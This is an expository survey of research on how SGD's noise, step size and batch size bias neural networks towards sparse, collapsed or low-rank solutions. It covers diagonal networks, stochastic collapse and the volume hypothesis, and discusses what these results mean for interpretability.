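In *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) found that larger steps brought SGD closer to the sparse solution but took full-batch gradient descent further from it. They fitted 20 examples with 30 inputs, 3 of them relevant, from a starting scale of 0.1. The full-batch result is the opposite of what we would expect if slow convergence and large steps both lower the effective scale.

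Their analysis uses the discrete training steps directly, without an SDE. Under gradient flow, the product uᵢvᵢ stays at its starting value α². A finite step multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope of the mini-batch loss with respect to bᵢ, so each step multiplies the product by 1 − 4η²gᵢ². The effective starting scale for each coordinate is set by the product that remains at the end of training, so it depends on the sum of that coordinate's squared slopes.

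Mini-batches change those sums. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the target is x₁, and training begins at b = 0 with half the squared error as the loss. On the full dataset, the slope is about −1 for b₁ and about 0 for every other coefficient. The squared slopes are therefore about 1 and 0, so gradient descent lowers the effective scale only for the relevant input, whose coefficient then receives a heavier penalty than the irrelevant ones. On a single example, the slope is −x₁² for b₁ and −x₁x₂ for b₂. The average squares of these slopes are 3 and 1, so SGD shrinks the effective scales much more evenly, and the resulting penalty is close to the plain ℓ1 norm.

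Large step sizes harm gradient descent most just below the size at which training diverges. At these step sizes, the relevant coefficients oscillate and drift towards zero, while the irrelevant ones hardly move. With SGD, all coefficients fluctuate.

Even and colleagues prove that if training converges to a perfect fit, the end point minimises Q with the effective starting scale, apart from a small correction, for any sequence of steps. They prove convergence only for moderately large steps. The comparison of the squared slopes also relies on their observation in simulations that the first few steps largely determine the pattern for the whole run. The total shrinkage grows with η/B, as in the other analyses.

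Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's proof for deeper diagonal networks also covers mini-batch SGD. *Mind the Drift* (2026) studies diagonal networks at large learning rates.

### Plateaus in the loss

Mini-batch noise fades as the errors shrink, so a network that quickly fits its data is exposed to little of it. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that large steps keep the noise from fading by holding the loss roughly constant, an effect they call loss stabilisation.

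A step of SGD on one example out of n is exactly equivalent to a full-batch step with altered targets. The altered targets match the network's current outputs on all the other examples, so those errors become zero, and the error on the chosen example becomes n times as large. SGD is therefore gradient descent with a particular form of label noise. The variance of this noise is proportional to the training loss, so it stays roughly constant while the loss is on a plateau.

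They prove that such plateaus exist in a model with one weight, which outputs θ²x when the correct output is x. The loss is zero at θ = 1. When x is always 1 and the step size is 1.1, the update is θ ← θ + 1.1·θ(1 − θ²), and θ ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12, on either side of the solution. On a purely quadratic loss, steps this large relative to the curvature would make training diverge. The theorem covers inputs that vary at random within a narrow range, and guarantees that the loss stays between two positive levels as long as the step size doesn't change.

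For general networks, they propose that the slow movement during a plateau follows

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηδ) · φ(θ)ᵀ dW,

where δ is the level of the loss and φ(θ) is a table with a row for each training example and a column for each weight. Its entries are the slopes of the network's output. This equation is a model and not a theorem about SGD, though Andriushchenko and colleagues checked it against simulations.

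For diagonal networks, earlier mathematical work on a similar equation shows that the coefficients outside the sparsest solution then shrink to zero exponentially fast, while the others stay at a distance of order √(ηδ) from their correct values. Reducing the step size afterwards lets the network settle on the sparse solution. For other architectures, Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise shrinks the columns of φ wherever the data allow it. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a unit's columns are smaller if fewer training examples activate it, so the conjecture predicts sparse activations. Nobody has proved the conjecture, although it is the step in their argument that matters most for interpretability.

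Their best-known illustration is a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Its test error ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the step size and when they reduced it. Longer plateaus gave lower test error, even though the training loss did not visibly fall during them. The experiment included weight decay, so it does not isolate the effect of SGD.

The experiments on sparsity used no weight decay. The measure of sparsity was the average fraction of one layer's activations that were both non-zero and distinct, counting units with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. A lower value means sparser features. The networks were DenseNets, another type of image classifier, trained on three image collections. In the last block of layers, the value was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, test error was 60% with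 small steps and 35% with large ones.

Smaller networks, which are easier to inspect, showed the same pattern. In one test, a network with 10 units in each hidden layer learned from 50 examples labelled by a network with only 2 per layer. All runs reached a similar training loss, but those that spent longer on the plateau had sparser activations and lower test error. In another test, 100 ReLU units fitted 12 points on a graph. After a long plateau, the fitted curve consisted of a few straight segments. The curve had become simpler because some units had stopped responding to the data, but their weights were not zero, so looking for sparsity in the weights would not have revealed the change.

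These measurements are good evidence that step-size schedules affect sparsity, but weaker evidence that noise is responsible, because larger steps change more than the noise. With small steps, the early and middle layers of the deep networks stayed close to their random starting values, as in lazy training, so the comparison is partly between networks that learned new features and networks that mostly kept their initial ones. In diagonal networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues did run full-batch gradient descent with large steps, and it failed to find the sparsest solution, which agrees with Even and colleagues. The measurements also don't show whether sparser features cause the lower test error on natural images or merely accompany it.

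### Irrelevant inputs in the first layer

*How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) studies sparsity in the input weights. The support of a target function is the set of inputs that affect it. A network can ignore an irrelevant input by giving it zero weight in the first layer, or by passing it on and discarding it in a later layer. The outputs may be the same, but a researcher can read the support from the first layer's weights only in the first case.

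Their Theorem 1 covers fully connected linear networks of any depth with squared error. It assumes that the relevant and irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated in the training data. Let w be a first-layer weight on the irrelevant input j, and let mⱼ be that input's mean square. On average, one step changes the weight as follows:

- full-batch gradient descent: w ← (1 − ηa mⱼ) w
- SGD: w ← (1 − ηa mⱼ − (η²/2B) a²c²) w

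The number a measures how strongly the later layers pass on the signal, and c depends on the fourth moment of the irrelevant inputs, which reflects how much their squares vary between examples. Both procedures shrink the weight, but SGD shrinks it slightly faster. The extra shrinkage is η times a term proportional to η/B.

A network with output a·w·x shows where the additional term comes from. The two training inputs are 1 and 3, both with a target of 0, and the loss is half the squared error. If ηa² is 0.05 and a changes little, full-batch gradient descent multiplies w by 0.75 at each step, which leaves 56% of its initial value after two steps. SGD multiplies w by 0.95 for one example and by 0.55 for the other, which leaves 52%. The average factor is 0.75 in both cases, but two unequal factors have a smaller product than two equal factors with the same average.

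This faster shrinking matters because both procedures can stop before w reaches zero. If a reaches zero first, the later layers no longer transmit the signal, the gradient for w vanishes, and w stops changing. For diagonal networks with random starting weights, Beneventano and colleagues prove that full-batch gradient descent is unlikely to remove all the irrelevant inputs in the first layer. With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, the probability that it removes them all is below one in a thousand.

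They therefore divide training into two phases. In the first, which takes on the order of 1/η steps, the loss falls and the network learns to ignore irrelevant inputs in some layer. Full-batch gradient descent with a stable step size stops after this phase. SGD can enter a second phase, in which it moves among solutions with the same loss and reduces the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs to zero.

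The second phase requires noise that persists at the minimum, for example because the labels are noisy or the model cannot fit them exactly. In the network a·w·x, suppose the input is always 1 and the targets are 1 and −1. The best output is 0. At w = 1 and a = 0, the average gradient is zero, so full-batch gradient descent does not change the weights. With a step size of 0.1, SGD on the first example moves a to 0.1. On the second, it moves a to −0.01 and w to 0.989. The output is almost back at 0, but w has shrunk by about 1%. If the process continues, both weights approach zero. The network computes the same function at the end as at the beginning, so in this phase the noise selects between different weights for one function.

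For a two-layer diagonal network, this takes on the order of B/η² steps, ignoring other factors. With B = 32 and η = 0.01, that is 320,000 steps, whereas 1/η is 100. The bound grows extremely fast with depth, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that a deep network will complete the second phase in a realistic training run.

Beneventano and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data with 15 inputs, where the target was either the sum of five of the inputs or the sine of that sum. They included each example twice, once with a small random amount added to the target and once with the same amount subtracted, which guaranteed the persistent noise that the theory requires. Under full-batch gradient descent, the first-layer weights on the ten irrelevant inputs eventually stopped shrinking. Under SGD, they kept shrinking towards zero, at a speed roughly proportional to η/B. The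 two methods reached similar final losses. Weight decay gave the same result as SGD without mini-batches.

ReLU networks do not always behave this way. Each unit is active on only some examples, so an input that is uncorrelated with the errors overall may be correlated with them on those examples. Some first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs can then grow. In the experiments with ReLU networks, some rows of weights converged as the linear theory predicts and others did not. For both linear and ReLU networks, Beneventano and colleagues prove that weight decay removes irrelevant inputs from the first layer, with or without mini-batches, if the step size is small enough.

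### Smaller batches and interpretability

Beneventano and colleagues conclude from these results that smaller batches make features easier to interpret. They trained ordinary fully connected networks on MNIST with different batch sizes and plotted which pixels the first layer used. The networks had comparable test losses, but the first layer identified the relevant parts of the image more clearly in those trained with smaller batches.

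The test on CIFAR-10 was further from the theory. Photographs have no obviously irrelevant pixels, so Beneventano and colleagues froze a trained ResNet and trained a small network on the 512 numbers it computes for each image. To decide which of these numbers were irrelevant, they first trained the small network with strong weight decay and treated the result as the truth. The small network again concentrated on a limited set of directions under SGD. This supports the claim about the small network's first layer, but does not show how batch size affects the ResNet's features, because the ResNet was frozen.

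Even in the simplest case, mini-batch noise does not affect every weight. Some pixels, such as those in the corners of MNIST images, are always blank. The gradient for their first-layer weights is therefore zero, and these weights keep their random starting values unless weight decay removes them. A plot of the raw weights could then show nonzero values at pixels where the network has never received a signal.

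A sparse first layer also need not have interpretable features. The theorem defines relevance for directions in the input space, and a relevant direction may combine many pixels, so removing the irrelevant directions could leave no pixel with a zero weight. The theorem does not determine how the hidden units divide the relevant directions among them. Beneventano and colleagues compared plots and weight matrices, but did not test whether people could explain or predict what individual units do. The sparse activations that Andriushchenko and colleagues measured may not be interpretable either, since a unit that is active on few images may still respond to several unrelated things.

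## The view that training collapses onto smaller subnetworks

If mini-batch noise keeps shrinking the weights that the data do not need, whole neurons may eventually reach zero, making the network sparse at the level of neurons. A neuron whose weights are all zero cannot recover, and identical neurons stay identical. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) builds its theory on these two facts.

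### Regions that SGD cannot leave

An invariant set is a region of weight space that SGD never leaves once inside, whatever the step size, batch size or choice of mini-batches. Some examples are trivial, such as all of weight space or a single point that fits every training example perfectly. Chen and colleagues focus on regions where a neuron is zero or where two neurons are identical.

A tanh hidden neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a adds a·tanh(wx) to the network's output. If the loss is r², where r is the error, the gradient is 2r·tanh(wx) for a and 2r·a·x·(1 − tanh²(wx)) for w. When a and w are both zero, both gradients are zero for every example, so no mini-batch can change either weight. If only w is zero, its gradient is 2r·a·x, which can be nonzero, so training can make the neuron active again. The same argument applies to deep networks with any activation function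 that outputs zero when its input is zero, provided the neuron's bias is zero. ReLU and GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, both have this property.

Two neurons in the same layer with equal incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights have the same activity and receive the same error signal. Their gradients are therefore equal on every example, so the neurons stay identical. Together they act as one neuron with twice the outgoing weight.

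Both results follow from symmetries of the network. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the output unchanged. Let d be the difference between the two neurons' weights. The swap turns d into −d, so the loss is the same on both sides of d = 0. The slope in the direction of d must then be zero at d = 0, because otherwise the loss would be higher on one side than the other. This holds for the loss on each example, so no mini-batch gradient points out of the region. For the zero neuron, the symmetry is a change of sign, because (−a)·tanh(−wx) equals a·tanh(wx). GELU has this symmetry only approximately, but the theorem of Chen and colleagues allows a mismatch that shrinks faster than the distance to the region.

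A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 200 regions where one neuron vanishes and 9,900 where two neurons in the same layer coincide. Random starting weights lie in none of these regions, so something must draw training towards them.

### Growing on average, shrinking in practice

Chen and colleagues explain the attraction with geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of a quantity that changes by random percentages. For a positive weight θ it is

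dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB,

where μ is the growth rate, ζ is the strength of the noise and dB stands for the random Gaussian pushes. The noise equation for SGD takes this form close to an invariant set in one dimension, because the gradient and the noise are both zero at the set and grow in proportion to the distance from it. The logarithm of the weight obeys

d(log θ) = (μ − ζ²/2) dt + ζ dB.

The noise in this equation has a constant size, so the sign of μ − ζ²/2 determines the weight's long-run behavior. If μ is less than ζ²/2, the weight tends to zero.

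Suppose μ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5. In a rough version with discrete steps, each step multiplies the weight by 1.6 or 0.6 with equal probability, so the weight grows by 10% per step on average. But one step up and one step down leave it at 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 of its starting value. After two steps, the four equally likely multiples of the starting weight are 2.56, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.36. Their mean is 1.21, but three of the four are below 1.

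In the continuous version, the logarithm of the weight drifts at 0.1 − 0.125 = −0.025 per unit of time. After 100 units, the mean weight over many runs has grown about 22,000-fold, while the median has fallen to 8% of its starting value. About 31% of runs are still above where they started. After 400 units the share is 16%, and it keeps falling towards zero. A few runs with very large weights account for the growing mean, but an engineer who trains a network once will probably see the weight shrink.

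The variance ζ² is proportional to η/B. Halving η/B lowers ζ² from 0.25 to 0.125, and the drift becomes 0.1 − 0.0625 = +0.0375. The weight therefore does not collapse to zero, and its median after 100 units of time is 43 times its starting value.

The formal definition of attraction is local. A set is stochastically attractive if a run that starts close enough to it will stay close forever with probability as near to one as we like. This does not guarantee that a run starting far away will ever reach the set.

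### Collapse against the training loss

In this example, μ is positive because moving the weight away from zero lowers the training loss. Zero is a local maximum of the loss, but the noise still keeps the weight there. Chen and colleagues credit earlier work by Liu Ziyin and co-authors with observing that SGD can converge to a local maximum.

They illustrate it with the loss (θ² − 1.5)²/4, which is zero at θ = ±1.22 and has a peak of 0.56 at θ = 0. Near the peak the growth rate is 1.5, so collapse should begin when ζ exceeds √3 (about 1.73). In their simulations, weights settled near the two minima when ζ was 0.1. At ζ = 1 the weights spread out, and according to the formula for the long-run distribution, their most common values are ±0.71. At ζ = 2.5 they collapsed onto the peak. The transition was abrupt and occurred where the theory predicted.

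In the analyses of diagonal networks, training still reached a perfect fit, and noise only influenced which one. If training collapses onto a smaller subnetwork, noise can leave the network with a higher training loss than it could have reached. The result is then not one of many equally good fits to the training data, though it may still predict new data better.

Chen and colleagues derive a condition for when a single neuron a·σ(wx), where σ is the activation function, is drawn to zero. The zero state is attractive if the noise term σ′(0)·ηζ²/2 is larger than the signal |Σxy|/Σx², which is the steepness of the best-fitting line through the origin. Here ζ now measures random noise added to the targets. With tanh, σ′(0) is 1, so a neuron learning y = 0.2x is drawn to zero once ηζ² exceeds 0.4.

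With many weights, an invariant set may attract along some directions and repel along others, and Chen and colleagues prove only a sufficient condition for attraction. They also analyze the continuous equation instead of SGD's discrete steps. Their single-neuron result relies on injected label noise, which stays at full strength when the network fits the data, whereas mini-batch noise fades.

### Vanishing and duplicate neurons in image classifiers

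Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers. They trained VGG-16, a plain stack of layers, on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced the ReLU units with GELU because the rescaling symmetry of ReLU may create larger invariant sets, which would complicate the search.

For two neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights form the vectors v and w, they computed the distance 2‖v − w‖²/(‖v‖² + ‖w‖²). It is 0 for identical neurons and 2 for neurons with perpendicular weight vectors. They grouped neurons closer than 0.1 as duplicates, which means a cosine similarity above 0.95 when v and w have equal norms. They counted a neuron as vanished if the norm of its weights was below 10% of the largest in its layer. The layer's independent neurons are those left after removing vanished neurons and merging duplicates.

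After 100,000 training steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, some layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons, though others showed little collapse. When Chen and colleagues sorted the neurons by their incoming weights alone, the outgoing weights fell into the same clusters, as expected near an invariant set, where neurons in a cluster must match in both sets of weights. Larger step sizes usually left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent neurons dropped sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels rises from 256 to 512.

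ResNet-18 has skip connections, which add one layer's activity to a later layer's. A neuron at the end of a skip connection is trapped only if the neuron at the start of the connection satisfies the same condition. Chen and colleagues believe this is why the fraction of independent neurons rose and fell from one layer of ResNet-18 to the next.

They also tested whether collapse could explain why long training with large steps helps. They trained both networks at a step size of 0.1, then cut it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. The loss and test accuracy had already levelled off by 10,000 steps. Networks whose step size was cut later had fewer independent neurons at the time of the cut and higher final test accuracy. The results are averages over eight runs.

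All these runs used weight decay of 0.0005, which makes it hard to attribute the collapse to noise. Without momentum, each step multiplies a weight that receives no gradient by 1 − 0.0005η, where η is the step size. After 100,000 steps, 0.7% of the weight remains at a step size of 0.1, compared with 61% at 0.01. At a step size of 0.1, 61% remains after 10,000 steps and 14% after 40,000. Weight decay alone would remove more unused neurons at larger step sizes and over longer training, which is the pattern that Chen and colleagues attribute to stochastic collapse. The runs also used momentum, which speeds up the decay.

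In another, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues mislabelled a random part of every batch while keeping the step size and weight decay fixed. More mislabelling led to more collapse. Weight decay alone cannot account for that difference, although wrong labels also weaken the average signal that keeps a neuron in use. The theory also predicts less collapse with larger batches, but changing the batch size at a fixed step size changed the number of independent neurons in complicated ways, which surprised the researchers.

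### Which signals survive

To connect collapse with performance on new data, Chen and colleagues trained a linear student network on data from a linear teacher network. A linear map is a sum of modes. Each mode maps one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value is its strength. The teacher had 64 inputs and 64 outputs but only 8 modes, with strengths between 0.5 and 1. They generated 1,024 examples and added random errors to the outputs, which introduced weak, spurious modes into the data. The student had two layers and could represent up to 64 modes.

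Under their assumptions, each mode develops separately. If a mode has strength s in the data and w² in the student, then

dw = w(s − w²) dt + √(ηζ²)·w dB.

Near w = 0, w follows geometric Brownian motion with growth rate s, so the mode collapses when s is below ηζ²/2. For example, if ηζ² is 1, the student never learns a mode with s below 0.5.

Cutting the step size lowers this threshold. Suppose ηζ² is 1 for 50 units of time and then falls to 0.1. For a mode of strength 0.3, the logarithm of w drifts at −0.2 before the cut, so w typically shrinks by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. After the cut the drift is +0.25, and w needs 40 units of time to return to its starting size. If training ends before then, the student will have learned the strong modes but not this one. In the experiment, averaged over 256 runs, students trained with more noise had lower test loss after the cut because most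 of the weak modes they missed were errors in the data.

The threshold depends only on a mode's strength, so the student would also fail to learn a genuine mode if it were weak enough. A trained network may therefore lack a feature that helps predict the target.

This analysis uses label noise and no weight decay. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the average strength of each mode follows the same path as in noise-free training with a squared-weight penalty with coefficient ηζ²/2. If so, noise and weight decay have nearly the same effect on the average student, and it is hard to tell from a single trained network which of them removed a mode.

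### Loss of rank without weight decay

The teacher–student analysis assumes that the student's modes start aligned with those of the data and that the noise acts on each mode separately. Together, these assumptions keep the modes from interacting. Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, drop both assumptions for linear networks with one hidden layer and find that the modes do interact.

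Varre and colleagues stack the two layers' weights into one matrix and track the product of its squared singular values, which equals the determinant of the matrix multiplied by its transpose. If any singular value is zero, the product is zero and the matrix has lost rank. Under gradient flow, the product never changes, so one singular value can shrink only if others grow, and a network that starts with full rank keeps it. With label noise, the product decays exponentially to zero from any starting point, and it decays faster with larger steps and stronger noise. The decay rate is deterministic even though the individual weights move at random.

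This theorem assumes no weight decay, so it shows that noise alone can reduce rank. However, the noise is injected label noise, and the result is for continuous time. Varre and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees only that at least one singular value approaches zero. If the product of ten singular values falls to a millionth of its starting size, one value may have fallen to a millionth, or all ten may have fallen to about a quarter. The theorem is also of little use for hidden layers narrower than the number of inputs and outputs combined, because the product is then zero from the start.

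They therefore derived an equation for the separate values, for networks with one output and uncorrelated inputs of equal scale. Let sᵢ be the larger and sⱼ the smaller of two squared singular values of the first layer. The equation contains the term

(sᵢcⱼ² + sⱼcᵢ²)/(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where cᵢ measures how strongly the output weights use mode i. The term is added to the growth of the larger value and subtracted from that of the smaller. If both c's are 1, it equals 3 for the values 2 and 1, and 39 for the values 2 and 1.9. Noise thus pushes similar values apart, while its multiplicative part pulls values towards zero. This makes it more likely that a few values stay large while others vanish than that all of them shrink together.

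Weight decay also reduces rank. *Neural Rank Collapse* gives an upper bound on the rank of weight matrices trained by SGD with weight decay, and the bound gets lower as the decay gets stronger. Low-rank matrices in a trained model are therefore weak evidence of stochastic collapse unless we know the model was trained without weight decay.

### Levels of symmetry

In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to symmetries of all kinds and propose that these divide the space of solutions into levels. In a layer of three neurons, for example, all three may differ, two may be identical, or all three may be identical. If each neuron has four weights, these levels have 12, 8 and 4 free parameters, and each more symmetric level lies inside a less symmetric one.

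Other symmetries define different levels. The attention layers of a transformer use the product of the query and key weight matrices to determine how strongly one position in a text influences another. As in a two-layer linear network, applying an invertible matrix to one and its inverse to the other leaves the product unchanged. The corresponding symmetric states have low-rank matrices, so an attention layer could collapse without containing any dead or duplicate neurons.

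On this view, training moves between levels in both directions. The data break symmetries, and regularisation can restore them later. Ziyin and colleagues trained a network from very small weights, so that its neurons were nearly identical at first. The loss fell rapidly when pairs of neurons became distinct, and stayed flat in between. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, symmetry breaking dominated in the early layers and restoration in the later ones.

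They also conjecture that regularisation keeps non-identical neurons a minimum distance apart. Since weight decay confines the weights to a bounded region, only a limited number of distinct neurons would fit, however wide the layer. They prove a special case of this conjecture. In their experiments, the dimension of a network's hidden activity stopped growing with width when they used weight decay or stochastic training.

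The best evidence that symmetry matters comes from an experiment by Ziyin and colleagues. A standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed neural collapse, but when they removed the network's symmetries, the variation within classes no longer vanished. This supports symmetry as a condition for neural collapse but does not identify what drives the network towards it. Ziyin and colleagues concede that symmetry alone is insufficient in most of their examples, and list weight decay, gradient noise and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) as mechanisms that can act with it. They suggest that SGD drifts towards symmetric states because gradient noise is weaker there, but say that this argument still lacks a formal treatment.

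### Effective width collapse

In ReLU networks, neurons can be redundant without being identical. A neuron with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 4 contributes the same output as one with weights 2 and 2. They are 0.4 apart on Chen and colleagues' distance scale, well above the threshold for duplicates. ReLU neurons can be merged into one if their incoming weights and bias have the same direction. Effective width is the number of distinct directions, and effective width collapse means that this number falls far below the number of neurons.

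Liang and colleagues prove an upper bound on effective width for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. Let P be the number of ways to divide the training inputs into two groups with a flat boundary, counting the case in which one group is empty. The trained network then has at most 2P − 1 directions. Three inputs on a line can be divided in three ways, so the bound is 5. The bound does not depend on the number of neurons, but it grows quickly with the data and is about 35 trillion for 100 inputs in general position in ten dimensions. A finite bound is a strong result for an infinitely wide network, but it does not explain why a network of realistic width would have only a handful of distinct neurons.

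The bound holds for any positive weight decay, but the proof does not cover training without it. The proof also adds Gaussian noise to every weight update and then takes the strength of that noise to zero. It assumes that the weights converge in a suitable sense as this added noise vanishes, which Liang and colleagues have not proved in general. As the network widens, the steps become so small that mini-batch noise averages out, and the limiting equation contains only the loss on the full dataset. Although the paper's title mentions SGD, its theorem therefore does not support the claim that mini-batch noise causes the collapse.

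### Fewer neurons and particular features

Even if collapse leaves a network with few distinct neurons, most of the theory doesn't predict what those neurons encode, which an interpretability researcher would still want to know. When two tanh neurons become identical, their shared incoming and outgoing weights can still take any value. The data and the rest of training determine whether the merged neuron responds to an edge, a colour or a mixture of both.

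Loss of rank is slightly more informative. If a linear network with three inputs has lost its response to x₃, a researcher can say that it ignores x₃. But loss of rank identifies only the space of inputs the network uses, not whether its hidden units represent x₁ and x₂ separately or as mixtures.

The teacher–student model predicts that the strong modes survive. However, the student starts with its modes already aligned with those in the data, so the analysis explains how noise selects among these modes but not how a network would find them from a random start.

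Liang and colleagues come closest to saying what the neurons encode. They prove that each direction in the trained network is active on at least one training input, and that no two directions have the same pattern of responses (active, inactive or exactly on the boundary) across the training inputs. For two opposite inputs with targets of equal size, they also determine where the neurons can switch on. If the inputs are −2 and 2 and have the same target, the learned function can bend only at −0.5 and 0.5. If the inputs are −0.5 and 0.5 instead, the function is a straight line. Changing the units of the input therefore changes what the neurons encode. For general data, the directions remain unknown.

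Collapse can even make individual neurons harder to interpret. If fewer distinct neurons remain than the task requires features, some features have to share neurons, as in superposition. Duplicate neurons also distort a common test of importance, which removes a neuron and measures the change in the output. Removing one of two identical neurons takes away only half of their joint contribution, so the feature appears less important than it is. Grouping neurons by both incoming and outgoing weights before the test, as Chen and colleagues did to count independent neurons, would avoid this error.

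## The view that the shape of the loss surface selects

In the explanations so far, something that happens during training determines which solution is chosen. A rival view is that simple solutions fill most of the weight space that fits the data, so almost any search would end at one. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) calls this the volume hypothesis. If it is right, the architecture mostly determines the choice before training begins, and the details of SGD are secondary.

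### How volume can favour simple functions

Suppose a classifier outputs + when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and − otherwise, and its only training example is the input (1, 0) with the label +. Only the direction of the weight vector (w₁, w₂) matters, so we can describe it by an angle, with 0° along the first axis. Every angle between −90° and 90° fits the example. Angles between −45° and 45° also label the test inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) as +. Larger fitting angles label only (1, 1) as +, and smaller ones label only (1, −1) as +. If we draw fitting angles at random, half of them label both test inputs +, as a rule that uses only x₁ would. A quarter label only (1, 1) as +, and a quarter label only (1, −1) as +.

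In a large network, functions' shares of weight space are far more unequal. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that the mapping from weights to functions gives simple functions much larger shares than complex ones. SGD doesn't draw weights at random, but if one function fills a million times as much volume as another, a moderate bias toward the second will not make it the more likely result.

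This argument is about functions and does not carry over directly to sparse weights. An exact zero has no volume, so a random draw never produces one. How common values near zero are depends on how the model is built. In the two-coefficient example, if we draw b₁ and b₂ from a standard normal distribution and keep the pairs that almost fit, the kept pairs are densest around (0.4, 0.8) and about 10% less dense around the sparse solution (0, 1). The diagonal network can compute the same functions, but its coefficients are differences of squares, which are often close to zero. If we draw its weights u and v instead, the kept coefficient pairs are about two and a half times as dense near (0.01, 0.995) as near (0.4, 0.8).

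### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the argument in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by comparing two probabilities for the same function. The first is the probability that SGD reaches the function from a random start. The second is the function's Bayesian posterior probability, which here means the fraction of random weight settings fitting the training data that compute the function.

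Their main network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units each, learned to tell even from odd digits on 10,000 MNIST images. To make functions countable, they defined a function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) functions. They trained the network a million times and counted how often each function appeared. Drawing random weights until a network happens to fit all 10,000 images is infeasible, so they estimated each function's Bayesian probability with a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide random networks.

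The two sets of probabilities matched closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. For these functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the Bayesian probabilities of all fitting functions vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews and for several optimisers, including Adam.

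The proposed explanation for the match is that a function with a huge volume of weights probably also has a huge basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. This should hold only while the differences in volume are large enough to outweigh all other factors, and one experiment supports that condition. When 20% of the training labels were randomised, the differences in volume shrank and the agreement broke down. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. SGD's test error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

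Training settings affected test error even with clean labels. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the step size then lowered it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order because they are small compared with the gap between any of these networks and a random labelling. They treat why networks predict new data at all and how tuning improves them as separate questions, and claim to answer the first.

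A more serious limitation for interpretability is that agreement on 100 labels cannot show which features the SGD-trained networks use, or whether they learned any. The infinitely wide networks that the Gaussian process describes learn no features, much like networks in lazy training, yet they predict the labels well. Most of the runs also stopped as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, which left little time for the slow changes that the noise and collapse explanations rely on.

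### Random draws that fit

Chiang and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis without using gradients. Their procedure, Guess & Check, draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies all the training examples correctly, and otherwise draws again. The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of examples, so the tests were small. Their talk *Loss landscape is all you need* describes tests of LeNet, an early image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights and 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A network of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images.

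Chiang and colleagues found that randomly drawn networks performed about as well as networks trained with SGD when the two had similar training loss. They normalised each layer's weights before measuring the loss, because scaling up the weights of a network that already classifies correctly can lower its loss. In the talk they acknowledge that SGD does much better without matching for loss, because most random draws that fit the training data have a relatively high loss.

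Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, reran the comparison and traced the similarity to SGD's starting weights. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNet models that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for random draws. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of random draws stayed about the same. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients nearly vanish once every label is right, and SGD stops with the decision boundary still close to the training images. The scale makes no difference to random draws, because multiplying a layer of this network by a positive number does not change the predicted classes.

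Peleg and Hein also started SGD from randomly drawn networks that already fitted the data. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, so SGD was moving from the typical region of fitting solutions to a smaller one that generalizes better. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD but not when drawn at random, which again suggests a bias in SGD itself. Deeper networks generalized worse when drawn at random, and usually when trained with SGD too, so Peleg and Hein attribute that effect to the architecture.

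*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the results of Chiang and colleagues hold with another loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. On this reading, the results depend mainly on how weights map to functions, and "loss landscape" is a slightly misleading name for that.

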